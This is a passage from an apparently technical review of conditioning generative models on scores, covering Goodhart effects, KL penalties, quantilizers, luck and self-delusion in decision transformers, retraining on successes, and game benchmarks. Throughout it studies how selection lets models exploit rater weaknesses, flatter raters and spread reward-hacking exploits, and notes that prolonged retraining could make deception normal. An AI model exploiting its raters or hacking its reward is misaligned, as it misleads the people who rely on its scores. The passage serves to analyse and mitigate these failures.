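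In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about conditioning on the score U being above a threshold that keeps rising, assuming that the error is independent of true quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of true quality, the average true quality of the selected attempts returns to the average of the base distribution. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit.

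An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let true quality follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and let the probability of an error larger than x be 1/x², for x of 1 or more. Numerical integration gives these results:

| Score must exceed | Share of attempts selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.81 |
| 5 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
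| 10 | 1.3% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.28% | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.02 |

Selecting roughly the top tenth of attempts by score more than doubles true quality, but selecting the top ten-thousandth barely raises it. An attempt can score 100 because its quality is extremely high or because the error in its score is extremely large, and here such errors are far more common. If every error were between 1 and 2, an attempt scoring above 10 would need a true quality of at least 8.

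A KL penalty does not help, because a policy can raise its average score by making a few enormous errors slightly more common. With the errors in the example, the following two changes both raise the average score by about 20 and leave true quality where it was:

| Errors made more common | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
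| above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | about 100 | 10,000 |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | about 100 | 10 million |

The KL divergence falls almost to zero as the errors get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is general. For any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The other two measures do reflect the change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures called Rényi divergences. KL divergence is towards one end of the family, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio is at the other, and a close relative of the chi-squared divergence is in between. They show that a limit on a suitable Rényi divergence keeps the expected score finite in cases where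 a KL limit fails, and that best-of-n sampling raises the score only slowly. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, the higher-order limits kept the proxy closer to a trusted reward than KL did.

Their theory covers only heavy tails lighter than the 1/x² tail in the example. A quantilizer needs no such restriction, because it caps the probability ratio at 1/q. The average error can therefore be at most 1/q times what it is under human behaviour, and the same bound applies to harm. The cap stops a small change in behaviour from producing a huge score, but it doesn't make a high score better evidence of good performance.

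To check whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model, then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The rewards for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, which implies light tails, while one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. The search found no sequence that a policy could exploit for much reward at a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

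Light tails make large errors rare, but they don't guarantee that true quality will keep rising with the score if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw true performance fall as models optimised reward models further. Their own theorem rules this out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so they suspect that the errors were not independent. They also construct a case in which the errors are normally distributed but affect only mediocre attempts, those within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from misjudged mediocre attempts. The paper gives the average true quality in the limit as 0, but it should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, because a better attempt needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Quality still stops rising, so the paper's conclusion holds.

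With heavy tails, dependence between quality and error can do much more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse a case where the largest errors fall on the worst attempts. For one choice of parameters, quality and error each have the same distribution as in the table above, but the average true quality of attempts scoring over 100 is about 0.0001 instead of 1.02, far worse than with no selection. By contrast, they find that true quality keeps rising with the threshold when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, even if the two are correlated.

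*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression for selection of a top fraction, with strong selection going from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Under certain conditions, even a proxy with little information can produce a gain if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. These results favour moderate selection, but choosing the right amount requires knowing how the errors behave.

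### Why a learned imitator constrains less than a human

Developers measure a policy's distance from a model trained to predict humans, because they cannot measure its distance from a human directly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can remove most of the protection that staying close to a human would provide.

Part of the trouble is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training a model on human data makes KL(human ‖ model) small, so the model gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. The penalty in reinforcement learning keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small. Neither limits the divergence that matters, KL(policy ‖ human), which is infinite if the policy ever does something a human never would. For example, suppose a human never presses a certain button, the model gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%, and the policy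 copies the model. Then KL(human ‖ model) is near zero and KL(policy ‖ model) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite.

Even a good predictor will make errors of this kind, because it should not rule out behaviour that its data cannot exclude. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an ideal predictor that weighs every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that behaves like the human, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises the score. Both programs fit any recording equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, about one millionth.

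A policy that waits for the event and then maximises therefore has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most 20 bits, or about 14 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms), however long it runs. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

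They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward depended on how positive another model rated the student's replies. The agent started from Mixtral's predictions and had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the KL budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it went silent only some of the time.

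When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The 20-nat agent's replies were empty more often in longer conversations, because most of its divergence occurs at the start. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

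A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 happen every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from the human data than from the model of it. They caution that the ideal predictor in the theorem could never run on a real computer, that the teacher in the experiment was rude but not catastrophic, and that nothing showed the agent chose silence for the reason given in the theorem.

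The experiment used reinforcement learning, but conditioning draws on the same learned model. Conditioning on an event of probability q produces a KL divergence of log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for the top tenth. More importantly, it can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most 1/q. Selecting once from the top tenth could therefore raise a one-in-a-million behaviour only to one in 100,000, whereas a KL limit of 14 nats would let a policy perform it every time. This advantage shrinks as the condition becomes more demanding. Conditioning on a result with a predicted probability of 1 in 22,000 produces the same 10 nats of divergence.

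Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true human model is in the set, which they can guarantee with high probability, the imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action. It therefore gives zero probability to anything the human would never do, and neither a KL penalty nor conditioning can raise that probability above zero. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to approximate the method with a reasonable amount of computation, and an agent built on it could not go far beyond human behaviour.

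### Unbroken vases

Part of the informal case for conditioning is that human data reflects norms the score ignores. If nobody doing an errand knocks over a vase, a model of their behaviour should not either.

The quantilizer bound supports this reasoning but also shows its limits. If no vase breaks in 1,000 demonstrations, people might still break one on 0.3% of errands, because at that rate about one set of 1,000 errands in 20 would include no breaks. Conditioning on the fastest tenth of errands could raise the rate to 3% if every break happened in that tenth because someone was hurrying. Such a link between high scores and broken norms is plausible. The best-paid tenth of salespeople, for example, may well mislead customers more than the rest do. The argument also assumes that the demonstrations include vases. If the demonstrators worked in empty rooms, the data doesn't show how people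 act around vases, and the model has to extrapolate when it first encounters one.

Advocates accept that unfamiliar situations may cause trouble but see some weak evidence in their favour. Image generators given a meaningless prompt still produced normal-looking pictures, and early language models answered nonsense questions in ordinary prose. This fits the Mixtral experiment, where the model wrote reasonable dialogue before training and the strange behaviour appeared once training searched its predictions for whatever scored best. Ordinary samples from a model are therefore poor evidence about what a strict condition will select from it.

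The claim about exploration is stronger. A reinforcement learner has to break some vases to discover by trial and error that they break, while a model trained on recordings breaks none in training. Any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings shares this benefit. It requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if not well, which is plausible for running a kitchen but doubtful for managing a power grid. The benefit is also limited to training. The model first acts when someone uses it, possibly in a situation that no demonstrator faced.

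Even some supporters of conditioning accept a further objection, that the highest-scoring policies are dangerous whether reinforcement learning or conditioning finds them. A model conditioned on the highest ratings will exploit the raters' weaknesses, and will do so more as the target rises. In the earlier calculation, conditioning on a score of exactly 100 produced the exploit every time, just as maximisation did.

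Conditioning lets a developer aim for less than the highest possible rating. If 2% of human answers earn their ratings by flattering the rater, conditioning on the top fifth can raise that share to at most 10%, while aiming for the maximum could raise it to 100%. But conditioning on the top fifth only produces answers as good as the better human ones. Anyone who wants better answers has to raise the target and accept a weaker bound.

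## Why an accurate predictor can act badly, and what retraining on its own behaviour does

A model that predicts the demonstrators perfectly can still act badly, even when the score measures exactly what people want. Its predictions describe what happened when the demonstrators acted, but a program acting on those predictions may not have the same luck or information, and it will not repeat the demonstrators' later mistakes. A larger network or more recordings will not fix the resulting failures. Retraining the model on its own attempts can remove most of them, but it also removes much of the protection that a single round of selection provides.

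### Selecting for luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem with a one-move game. The player has three options, and the demonstrators choose among them at random. The safe option always gives a reward of 1. The first gamble gives 1 half the time, but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The second gamble is worse on average and never gives exactly 1.

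A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies the demonstrators who received 1. They include everyone who played safe and half of those who took the first gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, whereas playing safe would return 1 every time. The recordings with a return of 1 include the gamble only when it won.

Paster and colleagues prove a general rule. With unlimited data, a conditioned model achieves the stated result every time if and only if knowing the result would not change the odds of anything the environment does:

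P(next situation | history, result) = P(next situation | history)

Here the history includes the player's latest action. A return of 1 fails this test because a gambler who received 1 must have won the gamble.

They also trained decision transformers on larger games. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where chance decides which tiles appear, the decision transformer won 57% of games with the best target return. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them made no difference. In Connect Four, the opponent avoided the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a player that put every piece in that column. The paper gives the decision transformer's best average return as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale where 1 means winning every game.

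Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do. It then replaces each recording's return with the average return of its group. In the gambling game, a group might hold all the recordings with the same choice, so winning and losing gambles would both be labelled −2.5, and a target of 1 would select only the safe option. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games and averaged 0.99 at Connect Four. It needs a network that can predict the environment fairly well, and the training that forms the groups can be unstable. It is also less simple than plain conditioning, because it averages over outcomes, as ordinary reinforcement learning does to evaluate actions.

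A little randomness is enough to cause trouble. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that conditioning finds the best policy, given unlimited data, under three conditions. The environment must be deterministic, the target must equal the best return achievable from each starting position, and some demonstrators must have reached that target. Suppose instead that each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε, that an attempt lasts H steps with at most one point per step, and that at least a share α of the demonstrators reach the target. With a well-chosen target, the model's average return is then within

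ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

of the best possible. For ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 1.3 points out of 10.

Their examples show how bad the results can be when the target is rarely reached. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 always chooses the second option and averages 0.01. Lowering the target to 0.99 solves this, but in another example no target helps. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the demonstrators take it 1% of the time. The other succeeds 1% of the time, and they take it 99% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of all successes, so the model conditioned on success chooses each with equal probability. It succeeds half the time, compared with 2% for the demonstrators and 99% for always taking the better action.

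### Thresholds that reward volatility

A threshold set too high can lower the average score, because it selects for luck. Russo compares thresholds with his faithful criterion, the rule by which a judge accepts each attempt in proportion to its score. In any situation, the immediate effect on the average score obeys

(gain under the threshold) / (gain under the faithful criterion) = √(Ĩ / I) × C.

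I is the action-influence under the faithful criterion, and Ĩ is the action-influence under the threshold. C is the correlation, across the demonstrators' actions, between how good an action is by one criterion and by the other.

Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1, which the demonstrators play equally often. One machine is steady and usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 and are volatile, with most payouts near 0 or near 1. The table works through a slightly simplified version, in which all the volatile machines have the same payout distribution, from the middle of the range he used:

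| Criterion for success | Steady machine passes | Volatile machine passes | Share of plays on steady machine | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the action-influence is 6.8 times as high as under the faithful criterion and C is 1, so the gain is √6.8, or about 2.6, times as large. With a threshold of 0.99, C is −1 because the steady machine is the least likely to pass, and conditioning does worse than no selection. In Russo's version the volatile machines differ from one another, so C changes more gradually, but moderately high thresholds still beat the faithful criterion and very high ones still lower the average payout.

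Luck also makes the conditioned policy harder to learn. Successful recordings include fortunate situations that the trained model will seldom reach, so part of its training is on the wrong situations. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(M × Δ / 2). Δ is the amount by which the network's prediction error over a whole successful attempt exceeds a perfect predictor's. M is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the successful recordings visit a situation to how often the ideal conditioned policy does. If Δ is 0.02 nats, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal when M is 1, and within 30 points when M is 9.

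M is always 1 when a language model writes a single answer, because chance events play no part. In a conversation, however, the model doesn't control the other person's replies, and Paster and colleagues count conversation among the random tasks where conditioning is likely to misbehave. Noisy ratings can also introduce luck into the single-answer case, since an answer may score well only because the rater was generous that day.

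### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Demonstrators often know things that the recordings leave out. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The record shows only the trades and the profits, and every trade made a profit. A perfect model of this record predicts that the trader will buy half the time, sell half the time, and profit either way. This is correct for the trader, but a program that trades on the model's predictions is choosing at random. It profits only half the time, while the model continues to predict a profit every time.

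The trader's decision to buy is evidence that the price will rise, because the trader had information about it, but the program's decision is a random draw and is not evidence about the price. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls it a self-delusion when a model treats both decisions as evidence.

Their example with five slot machines shows how the error can grow. The best machine pays out with probability 75% and the others with probability 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a program imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, and happens to play machine 3 and lose. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the model also counts the choice of machine 3 as evidence, because the expert is six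 times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. Multiplying 6 by 1/3 gives 2, so each losing play doubles the odds in favour of machine 3:

| Losing plays of machine 3 | Model's probability that machine 3 is best | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

In three sample runs of twenty plays, the imitator settled on a poor machine twice. Ortega and colleagues then corrected the calculation by treating the program's actions as *interventions*, a term from the study of causation for changes that come from outside the system. If θ stands for the hidden fact, the two calculations for a single play are:

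- with the error: P(θ | action, outcome) ∝ P(θ) × P(action | θ) × P(outcome | θ, action)
- corrected: P(θ | action, outcome) ∝ P(θ) × P(outcome | θ, action)

The correction drops the factor that treats the action as a clue. All three corrected runs ended mostly on the best machine.

Setting a target causes the same kind of error. Asking for a high return gives no evidence about how the game will go, but the model treats the return as an established fact. It therefore assigns more probability to any hidden condition that would have made a high return likely. Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason conditioning on a goal does not work in general.

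Language models may make similar errors. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the model's input. Because people who name an author usually know who it is, the model treats Maxwell's authorship as settled in the rest of its answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt includes most of what the human writers knew, and large when it leaves out much of it.

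An expert available during training can prevent the problem. The program acts, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training adjusts the model to predict the expert's answer. Recordings alone are not enough, because once the program does something different from the demonstrator, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the program's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem that remains even with a recording of every possible sequence.

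Douglas and colleagues found that the model's own attempts can replace the expert demonstrations as training data, provided that someone can observe the results. The model chooses without knowing the hidden fact, so a record of its attempts shows how often such choices work. They tested this on a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches correctly. Ten of the settings are the same in every game and five vary at random. The experts in the recordings know the whole code, so a model trained on them learns that the lock opens as soon as someone has flipped the last few switches, but a model without the code may need many tries.

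The researchers measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's prediction that the lock will open and the true probability. Retraining on the model's own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, cut the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. For comparison, a model that was certain an event would happen would score 1.39 if the true probability were 25%, and 0.18 if it were 84%.

The model's success rate at opening padlocks rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected its predictions, but the five varying settings were still unavailable to it in advance. A model trained from scratch on random play alone succeeded 0.05% of the time, so almost all of the skill came from the expert recordings.

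### Judging a first move by other people's later moves

A conditioned model can also underrate a good plan because the demonstrators usually failed to finish it. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrate it with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and any other sequence loses.

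Suppose the demonstrators choose at random. After a first diamond, they play two more diamonds a quarter of the time, so they win 1/4 of those games. After a first heart, they win 1/2. They start with each card equally often, so a third of the winning games began with a diamond. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time, compared with half the time for the demonstrators.

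But if the conditioned model starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started that way did, and so it always wins. Its first move still depends on how often the demonstrators won after starting with a diamond, although the model would play the rest of the game much better than they did. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3, of its games. The demonstrators won 3/8, and a player who always chose diamonds would win every game.

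The model loses games in this example only because a heart wins by chance. In a game without randomness, an accurate model conditioned on winning always wins. The problem in such games is a shortage of data, caused by the demonstrators' later mistakes. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first move leads to one of two paths. On the better path, the right move earns a full point, but the demonstrators make it only one time in ten. On the other, the right move earns half a point, and they make it half the time. If the game lasts 20 moves, conditioning on any whole-number target from 1 to 9 favours the poorer path, because more of the demonstrators who reached the target took that path. Only scores above 10 favour the better path, and fewer than one recording in ten billion scores that high.

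An algorithm that estimates the value of each position separately can solve this game with far less data. It needs a recording of each good move, but the recordings can come from different attempts. Conditioning cannot in general join the good opening of one attempt to the good ending of another, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that this remains true with unlimited data.

### Retraining on successes

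Suppose the conditioned model in the card game plays many games, and a developer trains a new model on them and conditions it on winning. The recorded players now finish a diamond opening correctly every time, so the diamond's record improves. In each further round, the odds of starting with a diamond are multiplied by 1 and the odds of starting with a heart by 1/2:

| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
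|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrators) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

After nine rounds the model starts with a diamond more than 99% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning on success always leads to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. Attempts must have a fixed length, the numbers of situations and actions must be finite, the only reward must be a success or failure at the end, and the first policy must give every action some probability in every situation. The proof starts with a task that has a single decision. If action a succeeds with probability p(a), each round multiplies its share by p(a), so after k rounds

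πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × p(a)ᵏ.

With repeated retraining, the ratio of a better action's probability to a worse one's grows exponentially, and in the limit only the best actions remain, in their original proportions. In a longer task, the same argument applies first to the final decision. Once that decision is nearly optimal, the success rates of actions at the previous decision settle at the values they have under good later play, and the argument then applies there too.

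Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example with two almost equally good slot machines, it takes 230 rounds for the better machine to receive 99% of the plays.

Retraining can also stall on a poor policy because, as Russo points out, success conditioning doesn't force the model to explore. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. An action that occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a model trained on that sample may never take it again.

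Douglas and colleagues tried repeated conditioning on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent who moved at random. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. When it moved second, its average rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after one round and stayed at 0.68 after two.

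Retraining clearly improved the play, but the experiment gives weaker evidence about why. If incoherence was the problem, the conditioned and unconditioned models should eventually agree. The divergence between them when moving first fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. The theorem predicts agreement only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict it, but two rounds of retraining were too few to confirm it.

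The theorem also guarantees the best policy only for the criterion that defines success. If success on the 100 slot machines means a payout above 0.99, repeated conditioning will lead the model to choose a volatile machine, because volatile machines exceed that threshold most often. Retraining stops the model from relying on the demonstrators' luck and mistakes, but it does not correct a badly chosen threshold.

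### When conditioning becomes reinforcement learning

If a developer collects new attempts after every small update, repeated success conditioning is the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Russo's proof is short. Let ρ be the network's success rate. REINFORCE changes the network's parameters in the direction that increases ρ fastest, which is the gradient ∇ρ. Success conditioning trains the network to predict the actions in successful attempts, by reducing a prediction loss L. At the moment when the network has just generated the attempts,

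−∇L = (1/ρ) × ∇ρ.

Keeping only the successes is the same as weighting each attempt by its reward, 1 or 0, and dividing by the success rate ρ. The standard formula for ∇ρ uses the same weights without the division, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. If 10% of attempts succeed, the conditioning update is ten times as large, and the developer can cancel this by reducing the step size.

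If a developer instead takes many training steps on the same attempts, the policy moves towards the success-conditioned version of the policy that generated them and stops there, however long training lasts. The limits on how far conditioning can move a policy apply to this single target, but not to the total movement when the developer keeps replacing the data.

### What retraining does to an exploit

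The 2022 advocates of conditioning proposed retraining as a way to surpass the best humans. In their method, *online generative modelling*, a model learns from human recordings, then acts, and its attempts are added to the training data. They preferred to select by rank, so that the target rises as the attempts improve. They hoped that new behaviour would spread slowly because it starts out rare, giving people time to notice and discourage anything undesirable. They acknowledged that a model left to retrain for long enough could come to produce reward hacking and deception as normal behaviour.

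The earlier exploit example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each new model learns only from the top tenth of the previous model's attempts. The first round raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to 1%, as before, and the other 99% are skilled attempts. In the second round, all the exploits land in the top tenth and make up 10% of it, and skilled attempts fill the rest. In the third round, exploits fill the whole top tenth, so the model trained on it uses nothing else.

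The quantilizer bound holds in every round, but it compares each model only with the one before it. Relative to the original model, the limit grows from 10 after one round to 1,000 after three.

The exploit spreads because the target keeps rising. If success always meant a score of at least 90, every attempt would succeed after the first round. Further rounds would leave the exploit at 1%, but they would also leave the average score at 90.1, so in this example further retraining improves the score only if the target rises.

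As a safeguard, the advocates suggested keeping a fixed proportion of the data human, for instance half. After the first round, the model uses the exploit 1% of the time and the humans use it 0.1% of the time, so exploits make up 0.55% of the mixed data. Selecting the top tenth raises this to 5.5%. In the next round, the mixture contains 2.8% exploits, and selection raises this to 28%. The following mixture contains just over 14%, more than enough to fill the top tenth.

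| Round | Exploits with no human data after the first round | With half the data human | With 95% of the data human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |

Keeping half the data human delays the outcome by one round. When a developer selects the top tenth, this safeguard prevents the exploit from taking over only if more than 90% of the data is human, because the model's own attempts then cannot fill the top tenth. With 95% human data, no behaviour can become more than 19 times as common as it is among humans, and the exploit levels off at 1.9%. But selecting the top 5.3% of human attempts once has the same limit, so this much human data removes most of the benefit of retraining. In the example, the average score rises only from 90.1 to 90.2.

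A delay is still useful if someone checks the attempts between rounds. A reviewer who looks at 100 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one exploit when the rate is 1%, and a chance of more than 99% when it is 5.5%. The exploit is easy to find but has not yet taken over for one round without human data, and for two rounds when half the data is human. This assumes that the reviewer would recognise the exploit and can act on it, for example by giving exploits a low score before the next selection. Recognising it is plausible for a bug that gives points in Qbert, but much less so for an answer that deceives its reader.

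Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to leave the failures of conditioning in place. A model that underrates long plans, or misjudges which events it can influence, may be less able to carry out certain harmful tasks, and a developer could choose the training data with this in mind. The paper doesn't test the idea, and its theorem implies that such a weakness would fade if anyone later retrained the model on its own successes.

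## Experiments in games and control tasks

In theory, a conditioned model should do better than its average demonstrator but struggle to beat the best recorded attempts. Researchers have tested both predictions in video games, simulated robots and chess. They have tested the effects of luck much less. When Paster and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had thoroughly evaluated methods of this kind in random environments, and the standard robot-control benchmarks are mostly deterministic. In most of these experiments the demonstrators were other programs, so the results are weak evidence about whether conditioning preserves human norms.

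### The first results, 2021 and 2022

Chen and colleagues trained decision transformers on four Atari games, using 500,000 of the 50 million steps that the DQN agent had recorded. They compared them with behaviour cloning on all the data, cloning on only the best tenth, and CQL, a reinforcement learning method that works from fixed recordings. CQL estimates the value of each action and deliberately keeps its estimates low. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and a professional player 100:

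| Game | Decision transformer | Cloning everything | Cloning the best tenth | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Each decision transformer score is an average over three training runs, which varied a lot. The Breakout score has a standard deviation of 97.5, so the lead over CQL may be due to chance. In Qbert, conditioning made no detectable difference, and CQL scored about seven times as high. The clearest result is that filtering the data to its best tenth failed, because it left only 50,000 steps, too few to learn a game from, whereas the conditioned model learned from all 500,000.

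The decision transformer's advantage over cloning the best tenth of the recordings disappeared with more data. Chen and colleagues also used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. On eight of its datasets and similar ones, the decision transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. Cloning the best tenth averaged 56.7, CQL 43.5 and cloning all the recordings 39.5. This fits the theory, in which filtering and conditioning give the same policy when data is unlimited.

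Another test from the same paper shows that selection can work even when the demonstrators have no skill. An agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and it earns a reward only at the door. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A decision transformer trained on 10,000 random attempts, about 310 of which would have succeeded, reached the door with the key 94.6% of the time. Cloning only the successes worked about as well, at 95.1%, while CQL reached 13.3%. With 1,000 random attempts, including about 31 successes, the decision transformer still succeeded 71.8% of the time.

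The transformer turned out to be unnecessary. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a plain two-layer network that takes only the current situation and the desired result as input. It was competitive with decision transformers and with value-based methods such as CQL in every group of tasks tested, although it was comparatively weak on recordings of random play. These results required careful tuning. The best networks were generally larger than those used in ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes sense because a conditioned network has to represent poor play as well as good play. A network's accuracy at predicting held-out recordings was an unreliable guide to how well it would perform, so a developer cannot choose the best policy simply by choosing the best predictor.

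The choice of what to condition on matters at least as much as the choice of network. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and the agent has to combine pieces of different recordings. Emmons and colleagues conditioned on the goal's location and beat all the value-based methods in their comparison, but when Brandfonbrener and colleagues conditioned on the return, the value-based methods won easily. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) later reported scores out of 100 on two sets of recordings from a medium-sized maze. The decision transformer scored 4.3 and 1.2, and RvS (probably in its return-conditioned version) scored 4.5 and 7.7, while a value-based method called IQL scored about 70 on both.

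Conditioning on a location works better than conditioning on a return because every recording is a successful example of reaching the place where it ended. With a return target, a recording of a robot walking competently to the wrong place counts only as a failure. However, the developer has to know that the task is to reach a place, and most tasks people care about aren't of that kind.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a task to show that the method needs good recordings. A point moves around a plane, earning 1 for each step in a central goal region and losing 1 for each step in a ring around it. The demonstrator wandered at random. The ring is larger than the goal, so even the attempts that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained. The conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though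 not as well as IQL.

The main exception in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' benchmark results is PEN-HUMAN, the dataset closest to the safety proposal. It contains recordings of people manipulating a pen with a simulated robotic hand. They perform well, but the recordings cover a narrow range of situations. The decision transformer did best on this dataset, and one of the value-based methods was highly unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that conditioning suits near-deterministic tasks where the demonstrators are already good but not optimal.

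In the largest of the early experiments, Lee and colleagues trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data consisted of 4.1 billion steps of play by DQN agents at every stage of training. The network's average score over the middle half of the games was 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data. Agents trained on a single game still did better. The researchers trained the network only once because of the resources required.

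The researchers used the exponential rule to condition the model on expert play. The result shows that one model can pick out strong play in dozens of games, but not that it outperformed the best games in its data, since the recordings include a lot of beginner play.

### Asking for more than anyone achieved

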